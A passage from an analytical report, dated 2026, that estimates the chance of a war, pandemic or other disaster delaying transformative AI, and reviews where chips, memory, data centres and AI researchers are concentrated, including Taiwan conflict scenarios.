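| 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.24% | 0.7% | 2.4% | 5.6% |
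| 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.9% | 11.3% |

The two lower hazards are the superforecasters' and the nuclear experts' estimates for a nuclear war that kills over 10 million people. The highest is the top of the range that simulations gave for a pandemic like the one in 1918. If wars and pandemics are independent, their hazards roughly add, so annual hazards of 0.24% and 0.5% give about a 7% chance of at least one over ten years.

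The formula treats *h* as known, but its value is uncertain. The middle half of the nuclear experts' estimates ran from about 0.05% to 1% a year. If annual hazards of 0.05%, 0.24% and 1% are considered equally likely, the average of their ten-year chances is 4.1%. Using only the middle hazard would give 2.4%. A small probability that the world is much more dangerous than it looks can therefore add a lot to the total.

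### When AI might arrive

Forecasts of advanced AI now range from next year to the second half of the century, partly because forecasters are predicting different achievements. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a system that outperforms leading professionals at office work. Metaculus users forecast when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system, which could happen before the system has any effect on the economy.

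The AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, expects the earliest dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
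|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in mainly non-physical jobs | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050, quartiles 2039 and 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system announced | Median November 2030, quartiles March 2028 and October 2036 |
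| Lifland and colleagues | Can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

The panel's dates are probably too late. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were the only group that mostly overestimated it, and they did so only slightly.

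The panel made a similar mistake about 2026. It forecast the length of the software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Anthropic's Mythos model raised the record to 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

AI forecasts have also changed quickly, which is a reason to be cautious about the earliest dates and to keep a wide range. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November forecast was another large change, prompted mainly by a report from METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, though it would not have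 been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published their response quickly and warned that it might contain modelling errors.

Transformative AI could come years after white-collar automation or the announcement of a general system, because it also requires robots, factories and power plants. Three to ten years now seems a better central estimate of the wait than 24 years, but the wait could be much longer, and that possibility accounts for much of the risk that a catastrophe comes first.

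### Why the late dates matter most

The panel's forecast divides conveniently into five equal parts. The quartiles split the 80% chance of arrival before 2100 into four parts of 20%, which leaves 20% for later dates or no arrival at all. Giving each part a typical date produces a rough version of the full sum, counted from the end of 2026:

| Arrival if no catastrophe intervenes | Probability | Years at risk | Catastrophe first at 0.24% a year | Catastrophe first at 0.5% a year |
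|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2039 | 20% | 7 | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| 2039 to 2050 | 20% | 19 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| 2050 to 2065 | 20% | 32 | 7.4% | 14.8% |
| 2065 to 2100 | 20% | 54 | 12.2% | 23.7% |
| After 2100 or never | 20% | 74, stopping at 2100 | 16.3% | 31.0% |
| All dates | 100% | 37 on average | 8.4% | 16.4% |

If the risk of a catastrophe is 0.24% a year, the chance that one comes before transformative AI is 8.4%, compared with 5.6% if the AI arrives in exactly 2050. The two groups with the latest arrival dates account for about two-thirds of the 8.4%. When the annual risk is this low, the chance is close to the annual risk multiplied by the average wait, and a few very long waits raise that average well above the median.

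The same method gives much lower figures for the Metaculus forecast. Its quartiles divide the possible arrival dates into four equally likely groups, for which typical waits of 1, 2.5, 7 and 20 years seem reasonable. The chance that a catastrophe comes first is then 1.8% if the annual risk is 0.24%, and 3.7% if it is 0.5%. About two-thirds of this chance again comes from the slowest group, although that group has only a quarter of the probability. The 20-year wait is a guess, because the published quartiles do not show how far the latest dates extend. A 40-year wait would raise the 1.8% to 2.9%.

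For someone who thinks transformative AI will probably arrive by 2030, most of the risk of an earlier catastrophe comes from the possibility that AI takes much longer than expected. They therefore cannot work out the risk from that date alone.

### Do the forecasts already include catastrophe?

The formula requires the probability that AI would arrive on a given date if no catastrophe intervened. Many forecasters instead give the probability that it actually will arrive, which is lower if they have allowed for disasters. Using such a forecast unchanged gives too much weight to late arrival, because it treats some futures in which a catastrophe stops AI as futures in which AI arrives late.

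Caviola and Saad (2025) illustrate the problem with a survey about another technology. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, they asked 67 researchers, forecasters and others when computers capable of subjective experience would exist. In their written answers, participants mentioned a "preemptive catastrophe" (extinction or another disaster that would prevent anyone from creating digital minds) far more often than any other obstacle. Caviola and Saad point out that this risk accumulates over time, so allowing for it lowers forecasts for later years more than for earlier ones. Participants who allowed for it would have given higher probabilities if told to assume no catastrophe.

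The survey did not ask how likely such a catastrophe was, but a made-up case shows how much it could matter. Suppose that every participant had assumed a hazard of 0.5% a year, and that any catastrophe would rule out digital minds for good. Dividing the probability of arrival in each period by the chance of getting that far without a catastrophe removes the allowance:

| Digital minds by | Median forecast | Same forecast without catastrophe |
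|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% | 41% |
| 2050 | 50% | 52% |
| 2100 | 65% | 72% |

The correction hardly matters before 2040 but adds seven percentage points by 2100.

Participants' other answers put a rough upper limit on the probability they gave to a catastrophe preventing digital minds. The median participant gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create them, which implies about a one in six chance that they are possible but never created. That probability also includes cases where the reason is regulation, a deliberate decision not to create them or technical difficulty. Some participants also counted humans losing control to AI as a preemptive catastrophe, so the share left for wars and pandemics is smaller still.

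AI forecasters often leave their assumptions unclear. The Forecasting Research Institute asked whether most of its panel would agree before 2100 that the system exists, so a catastrophe that prevented it would count as a "no". The remaining 20% could include disasters as well as regulation and technical failure. If disasters make up much of that 20%, the formula's last group is too large, but the panel's own estimate of the chance of catastrophe could be higher than 8.4%.

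Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has a category for dates after 2199, which would also cover AI that never arrives. In an earlier version of the forecast, that category held only 1.7% of the probability, which leaves very little for extinction or permanent collapse. A disaster that only delayed AI would show up as a later date. Forecasters also have little incentive to account for extinction, since no one would be alive to score their forecasts.

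In August 2026, the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would assume that AI develops "as fast as is technically feasible". Its earlier documents had implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical delays, but some of its forecasters had not allowed for any. The August forecasts therefore fit the formula well. In November, Lifland and colleagues assumed more narrowly that nobody substantially slows AI down on purpose. That does not rule out an accidental delay, such as a war. For dates within a few years, the difference would be small unless the risk of war is much higher than the hazards in the first table.

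### The 2023 estimate of 40%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders arrived at a far higher risk in 2023. Their chances of derailment past 2043 were 30% for war, 10% for pandemics and 5% for depressions, so the chance of avoiding all three is

70% × 90% × 95% ≈ 60%,

and the chance of derailment is about 40%. They had separate estimates for regulation (30%) and for delays caused by AI itself (10%), such as an advanced system advising people to slow down. Including those would bring the total to 62%.

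A 40% risk spread evenly over twenty years is about 2.5% a year, ten times the nuclear experts' estimate. Much of the gap arises because the two estimates cover different events. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only a 7% chance that a nuclear war between great powers would derail AI. Most of their war risk came from Taiwan, where an invasion could cut off the supply of AI chips with relatively few deaths. They cited six superforecasters who in 2021 gave a 14% chance that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people within five years. If the annual risk stays constant, the chance is 26% over ten years and 36% over fifteen.

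Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their pandemic estimate partly on a figure that researchers have since corrected. They took the annual chance of a pandemic like that of 1918 to be about 1%, or 18% over twenty years, relying on the original version of the historical study of epidemics and its warning that the risk could triple. The corrected study implies about 2% over twenty years, or 7% if the risk triples. If the chance that a natural pandemic derails AI fell in proportion, from 5% to 2%, the total risk of derailment would still be about 38%, because war contributes far more to their total than pandemics do.

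Correlation between the disasters is not a serious problem for the total either. A war over Taiwan could cause a depression, so multiplying the three probabilities as if they were independent counts some futures twice. The total would be 30% if every derailing pandemic and depression happened in a future that war had already derailed, and 45% if no two of the disasters happened in the same future. The estimate of 40% is between these extremes.

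A more damaging objection is that the estimates don't fit together well. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked how likely derailment was in a world otherwise on course for transformative AI, which they assumed would be building fabs and power plants much faster than in 2023. Many of those fabs would probably be outside Taiwan, so losing the island would do less damage. Yet their 75% chance that a severe war would delay AI long enough to derail it relies heavily on chip production being concentrated in Taiwan, as it was in 2023. The objection is weaker if AI arrives soon, because there would be little time to build fabs elsewhere.

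The assumption that AI would arrive late in the period has aged worst, since it left almost twenty years for something to go wrong. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advised readers with shorter timelines to cut the estimates but did not say by how much. A constant hazard of 2.5% a year gives a rough answer:

| Transformative AI would otherwise arrive in | Chance of a derailing event first |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 7% |
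| 5 years | 12% |
| 10 years | 23% |
| 20 years | 40% |

Even 7% is too high for the chance that a disaster delays AI past 2043. If AI would otherwise arrive in 2029, the disaster would have to set it back by 14 years. The 7% is closer to the chance of an event that delays AI by at least a few years.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also thought it unlikely that early AI would greatly speed up the development of better AI. They relied mainly on historical examples. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that powered them, and computers helped engineers design better computers, but both still took decades to have their full effect. The METR report is evidence against this view for software research. Lifland and colleagues calculate from its figures that AI has already sped up Anthropic's progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. The historical argument is still fairly strong for robots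 and fabs, which people have to build and install. Transformative AI in the strict sense could therefore take considerably longer than the automation of office work, and the ten-year row may be as relevant as the three-year one.

### If the danger rises as AI approaches

A constant hazard is a poor assumption if AI itself makes war more likely, for example because a country that is falling behind considers a preventive attack. Suppose that the hazard stays at 0.24% a year until two years before transformative AI would arrive, then rises fivefold to 1.2%. The chance of a catastrophe first becomes

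1 − (1 − 0.0024)^(*t* − 2) × (1 − 0.012)².

| AI would otherwise arrive in | Constant hazard | Fivefold hazard in the last two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| 10 years | 2.4% | 4.2% |
| 24 years | 5.6% | 7.4% |

The dangerous period of tension just before AI arrives adds slightly under two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, however far away AI is. That raises the total risk by about a third for someone who expects AI in 24 years, and more than triples it for someone who expects AI in three. Shorter timelines leave less time for accidents and natural disasters, but they still include this period.

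The fivefold increase is only an illustration. The length of the dangerous period is just as uncertain, because it depends on when governments believe that transformative AI is close. If they wrongly believed this for ten years, an annual risk of 1.2% would add up to an 11% chance of catastrophe.

The chance of a catastrophe also affects the case for slowing AI down, because any pause leaves more time for a war or pandemic to come first. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Under the assumptions above, with AI otherwise three years away, a five-year pause would raise the risk from 2.6% to 3.8% if the race resumed afterwards and was just as dangerous. If an agreement ended the race and kept the hazard at 0.24% a year, the risk over the full eight years would be 1.9%, lower than without a pause.

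## Where are AI chips, data centers and researchers concentrated?

How much a disaster delays AI depends partly on where it strikes, because a few places supply most of the chips, computing power and research. But a disaster in one of these places would not necessarily stop everything that depends on its supply. Buyers may have stocks, other companies may be able to produce more, or engineers may be able to change the design. The place's factories may also be too far apart for one earthquake to destroy them all.

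These are rough estimates of how long it would take to replace most of each supply if its main producers stopped completely:

| Supply | Main location | What could fill the gap | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge processors | Taiwan | Redesigning chips for Samsung's or Intel's fabs | Years |
| Fast memory for AI chips | South Korea | The American company Micron, or chips with less memory | Two years or more |
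| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | New packaging lines elsewhere | One to two years |
| The most advanced lithography machines | Netherlands | Nothing, though installed machines would keep running | A decade or more |
| High-purity quartz | North Carolina | Stocks, other deposits, synthetic quartz | Months |
| Helium | US, Qatar, Russia | Other producers, recycling, outbidding other users | Weeks to months |

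### Chips, memory and packaging

Klingler-Vidra (2026) writes in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* that TSMC makes over 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Lower figures for Taiwan usually include older processes. Van Gerven reports in *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* that in 2023 the market research firm TrendForce put Taiwan's share of capacity at 68% for processes of 16 nanometers or less and 80% for processes that use the newest lithography machines.

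Other companies also know how to make advanced chips. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had chips made with a 2-nanometer process on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did. But leading-edge fabs are already short of capacity, and adapting chip designs to another company's fabs would add to the delay.

AI companies could cope with a partial loss of processors more easily than a partial loss of memory or packaging. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the leading American designers of AI chips, used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, personal computers and network equipment. If a disaster destroyed half of the fabs, AI companies could therefore outbid phone makers for the surviving capacity, provided it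 suited their designs.

By contrast, the four companies took 80% to 85% of TSMC's advanced packaging in late 2025 and nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that sits beside the processor. Losing half of the packaging would cut their chip production by about 40%, and losing half of the memory would halve it once stocks ran out. Two of the three companies that make this memory, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. All three are effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024, but it eased during 2025 as TSMC added capacity. AI chips are also moving to newer processes and taking a larger share of the wafers, which leaves less room to cope with a loss of processors.

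### Machines and materials

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which fabs need for processes of 5 nanometers or less. ASML is the closest thing in the industry to a single point of failure, but losing it would reduce chip production slowly. Existing fabs could keep using their machines as long as spare parts lasted, but new fabs couldn't get any. Chinese manufacturers have made fairly advanced chips with older machines by exposing each layer several times, which costs more and spoils more chips.

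Two mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply over 80% of the world's high-purity quartz, according to Hunterbrook's *We've Got a Lot of People Killed Here*. Manufacturers melt silicon for wafers in crucibles made from this quartz. Project Blue's *Sibelco rushes to re-establish HPQ production* (2024) reports that both producers stopped on September 26, 2024, as Hurricane Helene approached. One of them, Sibelco, announced two weeks later that it had restarted production, and it also resumed shipments. Stocks covered the short gap. However, the storm mainly damaged roads, railways and power lines, and the loss of the processing plants would have been much harder to withstand.

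Two Ukrainian companies made about half of the world's chip-grade neon, which some lithography lasers need, until Russia's invasion halted production at both in 2022. Neon prices soared, but no major chipmaker is known to have stopped production. Chipmakers used their stocks, recycled more gas and bought neon from other countries. They were better prepared because prices had also jumped after Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

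### What earthquakes have done to fabs

The April 2024 earthquake was Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, yet TSMC had more than 70% of its tools running again within ten hours. It had to scrap some unfinished wafers, but Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Estimates TWD 127.7 Billion Damage from Taiwan Earthquake* reports no power cut, no structural damage to the fabs and no damage to the most advanced lithography machines. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* puts the loss at about NT$3 billion (roughly $90 million) after insurance.

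A weaker earthquake in January 2025 cost TSMC more, NT$5.3 billion, because it struck closer to the fabs in the south. Up to 20,000 wafers were in the affected production lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers*. A wafer can take three months to make, so even a short stoppage can lose months of work if wafers are scrapped. TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025) reports that normal production resumed within a few days. The loss was about 0.6% of TSMC's revenue for the quarter.

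The Japanese earthquake of March 2011 did far more damage. It stopped plants that made about a quarter of the world's silicon wafers, and it wrecked a fab at Naka where Renesas made many of the control chips used in cars. The fab restarted after nearly three months and took about six to return to its earlier output, even though customers sent many workers to help with repairs. Carmakers around the world had to cut production because few had a second supplier.

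An earthquake directly under one of Taiwan's main chip clusters could cause damage closer to Naka's than to that of the two recent earthquakes. But TSMC's fabs in Taiwan are in three main clusters along the west coast, and one earthquake is unlikely to wreck all three. The main threats to all three at once are events that affect the whole island, such as an invasion or a blockade.

### What the war on Iran did to chip inputs

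The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in late February 2026 closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, to most shipping. Before the war, Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers. *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* (Aris, 2026) reports that the shutdown of Qatar's main gas plant removed 5.2 million cubic meters of helium a month from the market and that the price of helium had doubled by mid-March.

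Taiwan was especially exposed. Its chipmakers had bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). Other governments then made the shortage worse. Russia restricted helium exports in April (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*), and China followed in July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*). The United States had sold its national reserve in 2024.

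A consultant told The National (2026) in March that other sources could replace only about half of Qatar's helium supply. But chipmakers found new suppliers fairly quickly, and by July the United States was the largest source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). In November about 30% of the world's supply was still missing, but a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had heard of no company closing a plant. This is weak evidence that production was unaffected, since a company could have cut output without announcing it. Still, the chemist's account fits the forecast in Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) that chipmakers would outbid other users.

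Epoch AI cites an estimate that chipmakers use 24% of the world's helium. If total supply fell by 30% and they kept buying as much as before, everyone else would have about 40% less. Chipmakers can outbid other buyers because chips are worth so much more than the helium used to make them, but this would not help if a disaster stopped helium from reaching the fabs.

Electricity rationing would threaten chip production more than higher energy prices would. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea get 30% to 40% of their electricity from natural gas, and gas prices in Asia rose by about 70%. Epoch AI calculates that TSMC used about 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2024 but spent less than 3% of its revenue on it. If the price rose tenfold, electricity would cost TSMC up to 30% of its revenue, and it could still make a profit because its operating margin is above 50%. But Taiwan imports its gas by ship, and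 about a third of it came from Qatar. In a shortage, the government would probably cut off other industries before the fabs, but if the shortage lasted long enough, it might have to cut power to the fabs too.

### Data centers

Iran also attacked data centers directly. On March 1, drones damaged three Amazon sites, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirates region went offline. Customers normally spread their systems across zones to survive the loss of one, so losing two at once removed much of that protection. Banks and payment services had outages, according to Kahn (2026).

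The strikes did little damage to AI because the sites they hit were not AI data centers and the Gulf had little of the world's AI compute. Iran also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a huge data center under construction for OpenAI. Epoch AI thought fear of future attacks could lead to more cancelled projects in the region than the strikes did, but doubted the Gulf would ever have hosted more than a tenth of the world's AI data centers.

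Most AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went there and about 10% went to China. It is fairly spread out within the country. Of the 96 large AI data centers that Epoch AI tracked in November 2026, 14 were in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. The largest, in Indiana, had about 7% of their total power capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in September that its database covered 44% of global AI compute, so the Indiana site probably has about 3% of the world's AI compute.

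The densest cluster of data centers of all kinds is in Northern Virginia, which has nearly 12% of the capacity run by the largest cloud companies, according to TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest*. A long blackout there would be serious, but companies could move their most important work elsewhere and postpone the rest. A stopped training run can restart from its last saved copy. Destroyed chips are a bigger problem than a power cut, because replacing them requires memory and packaging that are in short supply.

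### A major earthquake in the Bay Area

AI researchers are more concentrated than the computers they use. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google, Meta and Nvidia have theirs further south in Silicon Valley. The whole area lies among active earthquake faults.

In September 2026 the US Geological Survey put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the Bay Area within 30 years at 74% (White, 2026, *Odds of major earthquake striking Bay Area in next 30 years increasing*), up from 72% in its *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (2016). The risk rose because stress on the faults had kept building without a large earthquake to release it. If the annual risk is constant, it is about 4.4%, which gives a 13% chance over three years and 36% over ten. That makes such an earthquake far more likely than a nuclear war or a pandemic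 like the one in 1918. But many earthquakes of this size would hardly affect AI companies. A magnitude 6.9 earthquake in 1989, centered in the mountains south of San Jose, killed 63 people, but most of Silicon Valley could return to work within days.

The most likely source of a large earthquake is the Hayward and Rodgers Creek fault system, which runs under Oakland and has a 34.3% chance of producing one within 30 years. HayWired, a 2018 Geological Survey scenario for a magnitude 7 earthquake on the Hayward fault, estimated about 800 deaths from the shaking and found that some households could be without running water for up to six months. If AI staff died at the same rate as everyone else in the region, a company with 5,000 employees there would most likely lose one person or none. Damaged homes, closed offices and broken transport links would disrupt its work far more than deaths would.

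The models, the code and most of the computers would survive. California is not among the five states with the most large AI data centers in Epoch AI's list, and companies keep copies of important files at several sites. Existing models would remain available to users. Researchers could work from other cities or from home, as they did during Covid-19, although this might be harder at companies that restrict access to their most valuable models for security reasons.

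If a Bay Area earthquake halved research at every leading American laboratory for three months, the setback would be about six weeks. Even if every earthquake in the Geological Survey's forecast were that bad, a 36% chance of one over the next decade would delay the expected arrival of transformative AI by only about two weeks. Such an earthquake would be a human and economic disaster, but delaying AI by years would take much worse losses of people.

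### How much do new sites help?

New fabs are slowly making chip production less concentrated. As of September 2025, according to the OECD, Taiwan could process 1.55 million wafers a month (in 8-inch equivalents) for logic chips below 20 nanometers, and the United States 0.84 million. This category includes many chips less advanced than those used for AI. Companies had planned or begun another 0.62 million in the United States and 0.47 million in Taiwan. If they finish all of it, American capacity will rise from 54% of Taiwan's to 72%. TrendForce expects the United States to have about 28% of the world's advanced capacity by 2030, according to SemiMedia.

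The extra capacity would help less in an emergency than these figures suggest. A fab in Arizona cannot replace one in Taiwan if its wafers still have to go to Taiwan for packaging, and every leading-edge fab depends on ASML. Memory could remain the tighter limit. Companies plan to add 1.71 million wafers a month of ordinary memory capacity in the United States, but 2.36 million in South Korea, which already has nearly twice as much as any other country.

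Cost also discourages diversification. Even with subsidies, fabs for older chips cost about 10% more to build in the United States than in Taiwan and up to 35% more to run, according to Haver Analytics. Buyers who are not worried about a disaster tend to choose the cheapest supplier, as Taiwan's growing dependence on Qatari helium shows.

Data centers are easier to spread out because they don't need a local network of specialized suppliers. They mainly need electricity. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that how quickly a site can get power matters more to its returns than energy costs or taxes. Companies therefore choose places where they can connect quickly, whether or not those places are safe. A data center in the Gulf gives its owner some protection against an American blackout, but the site is exposed to Iranian drones. Since American sites are already far apart, those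 abroad mainly help against disasters that affect the whole country.

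## What would a war over Taiwan do to AI development?

A war could stop all of Taiwan's chip production at once. China regards the island as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force, but it could also apply pressure without invading. In a quarantine, Chinese coast guard ships would stop and inspect vessels bound for Taiwan, which China would describe as enforcing its own customs law. A blockade would cut off most or all trade and is an act of war under international law. China would probably begin an invasion with missile strikes and a blockade, then land troops.

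### How likely is a conflict?

American officials have long planned around 2027. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who then commanded American forces in the region, told Congress that China could threaten Taiwan within six years. *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026) reports that General Ronald Clark, Davidson's chief of staff at the time, now calls 2027 a deadline for American readiness rather than a forecast.

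In March 2026, American intelligence agencies concluded that China did not plan to invade in 2027 and preferred to gain control without force, according to Reuters (2026). Some China specialists told The Washington Times (2026) that this conclusion was mistaken. By October, officials thought an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely (The Straits Times, *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline*, 2026). Xi Jinping's purges have left two active members on the seven-seat commission that runs China's military, and Chinese leaders want to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. The officials expect the danger to rise if the ruling party, which stresses Taiwan's separate identity, wins again. The party made large gains in local elections in November 2026 but failed to unseat opposition incumbents in key cities (Ha, *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*,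 2026).

Chinese military activity around Taiwan is a poor warning sign of an invasion. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) describes a record day of activity, but *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't* (Yang, 2026) attributes the autumn surge to several overlapping operations. China could also hide preparations for an invasion among such operations.

Several forecasting sites give numbers. Metaculus users have been answering *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) since 2022. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) covers any invasion, blockade or attack on the main island, while people bet money on Polymarket's *Will China blockade Taiwan by in 2026?*

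| Source | Date of forecast | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | November 2025 | Full-scale invasion before 2028 | 10% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | Full-scale blockade before 2030 | 40% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | Full-scale blockade before 2035 | 70% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | November 2025 | Invasion, blockade or attack within six months | 1% |
| Polymarket | June 2026 | Blockade of at least 24 hours by the end of 2026 | 7% |

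The Metaculus forecast for an invasion works out at about 5% a year, roughly the same as the nuclear experts' 2024 forecast of 25% by 2030. The RAND figure is about 2% a year, even though it includes blockades and other attacks. A 2% to 5% annual chance of invasion seems reasonable, probably nearer 2% in 2027 and nearer 5% from 2028. That range gives a 6% to 14% chance over three years and 18% to 40% over ten.

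The forecasts for a blockade are harder to believe. Metaculus users gave a blockade about a 12% chance per year, but only 90 people had answered, and the Polymarket figure is based on about $23,000 of bets. Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* reports that Bloomberg's economists rated the likelihood of a blockade "very low", below that of war, because it could escalate without giving China control of the island. A quarantine is more plausible. Lin, Hart and colleagues surveyed American and Taiwanese experts, and most expected a quarantine if China tried to coerce Taiwan within five years.

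An invasion would not necessarily start a war between China and the United States. In October 2024, forecasters answering Metaculus' *If China invades Taiwan before 2035, will the US respond* (2022) put the chance of an American military response at 65%. Combined with the range above, that gives a 1.3% to 3.3% annual chance of such a war. The 65% may be out of date. *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) found that 68% of 79 specialists thought China considered the United States less committed to Taiwan than a year earlier. In the same survey, 41% thought the risk of a US–China war over Taiwan had risen and 24% thought it had fallen.

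Other surveys sound more alarming than they are. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) found that 70% of 447 respondents expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 50% two years before. This is the share of respondents who agreed with a statement, not a probability. All of them could have agreed even if each had thought the chance was only 51%. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Takeaways From CFR's 2026 Conflict Risk Assessment*, experts gave a crisis between China and Taiwan in 2026 at least a 50% chance, but they did the same for 28 of the 30 conflicts on the list.

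So far, the lower forecasts for the mid-2020s have held up better. There was no invasion in 2025, and the six months in the RAND question passed without an attack. Superforecasters gave a 14% chance of a conflict with at least 100 deaths within five years. That period is over or nearly over, and no such conflict has happened. This is only mild evidence against the higher estimates, since an event with a 14% chance does not happen about six times out of seven.

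### How chip production could stop

*If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a quarantine that lasts several weeks and kills dozens of Chinese and Taiwanese troops, until American warships escort merchant ships through and both sides back down. A quarantine this short might hardly affect the chip supply, because chips are light enough to leave by air and fabs keep some stocks of materials. But China could use inspections to control who gets the chips. At a launch event for a set of war games, Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, suggested that China might justify a quarantine by alleging violations of its laws on making or exporting chips.

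The main danger in a blockade is the loss of electricity. CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) describes 26 war games, each covering up to 20 weeks. If no ships got through, Taiwan would run out of coal in week nine, and its electricity production would fall to 20% of normal. That would power only emergency services, and Defense News (2025) reports that all manufacturing would stop, including chipmaking. Larger fuel stocks and other preparations could keep electricity production at about 80% of normal in week eight.

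Outside help changed the result. In one game, American and Taiwanese forces escorted convoys from Japan. Electricity production fell to 35% but recovered fully by the end. More than a hundred merchant ships were lost, and there were thousands of casualties on all sides. If China bombed the power grid, even successful convoys would not prevent blackouts. The games covered only 20 weeks, so they provide little evidence about a longer siege.

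An invasion would add physical destruction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, estimates that only two or three plants run the process used to make most AI chips, so a few missiles could do enormous damage. China would have reason to spare the plants, but many military targets are close by. Even undamaged plants would need engineers willing to work, chemicals from Japan, software from the United States and machine parts from the Netherlands. After a Chinese victory, sanctions could cut off these supplies for years.

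The time needed to recover depends on the cause. These are rough estimates:

| What stops the chips | Time to recover |
|---|---|
| Inspections delay shipments | Days or weeks |
| Fabs lose power or materials in a blockade | Months after it ends |
| Engineers flee or refuse to work | Months to years |
| Foreign governments ban sales of parts and software | As long as the ban lasts |
| Bombs or sabotage destroy the machines | Three to five years or more |
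| China keeps the chips for itself | Until other countries build new capacity |

Taiwan's chip fabs might not survive even if China lost the war. *CSIS Simulation Offers a Rare Look at US-China Clash over Taiwan*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the United States usually prevailed in 24 earlier war games of a 2026 invasion but could lose thousands of people. The major war that Greitens and colleagues consider also ends in a Chinese defeat, after several months of fighting that kill or injure 50,000 Taiwanese civilians. Their scenario is an assumption, not a prediction, but a war on that scale could easily wreck the fabs' power supply and scatter their workers.

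### What the economic estimates assume

Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimated that a US–China war over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global output. That is a larger loss than either Covid-19 or the 2008 financial crisis caused. Bloomberg put the cost of a blockade at 5.3% of global output. Greitens and colleagues cite an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that a limited conflict would cost at least $2 trillion to $3 trillion.

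The war estimate assumes a year of fighting, although Bloomberg's economists think a few months is plausible. It also assumes that trade between the United States and China stops completely, ports across East Asia lose capacity, and financial markets take a shock like the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The fighting is assumed to stay in the region, without nuclear weapons. Losing Taiwan removes 62% of the most advanced processors and 31% of less advanced ones. Together with the other disruptions, this cuts production of advanced electronics outside China by 75%.

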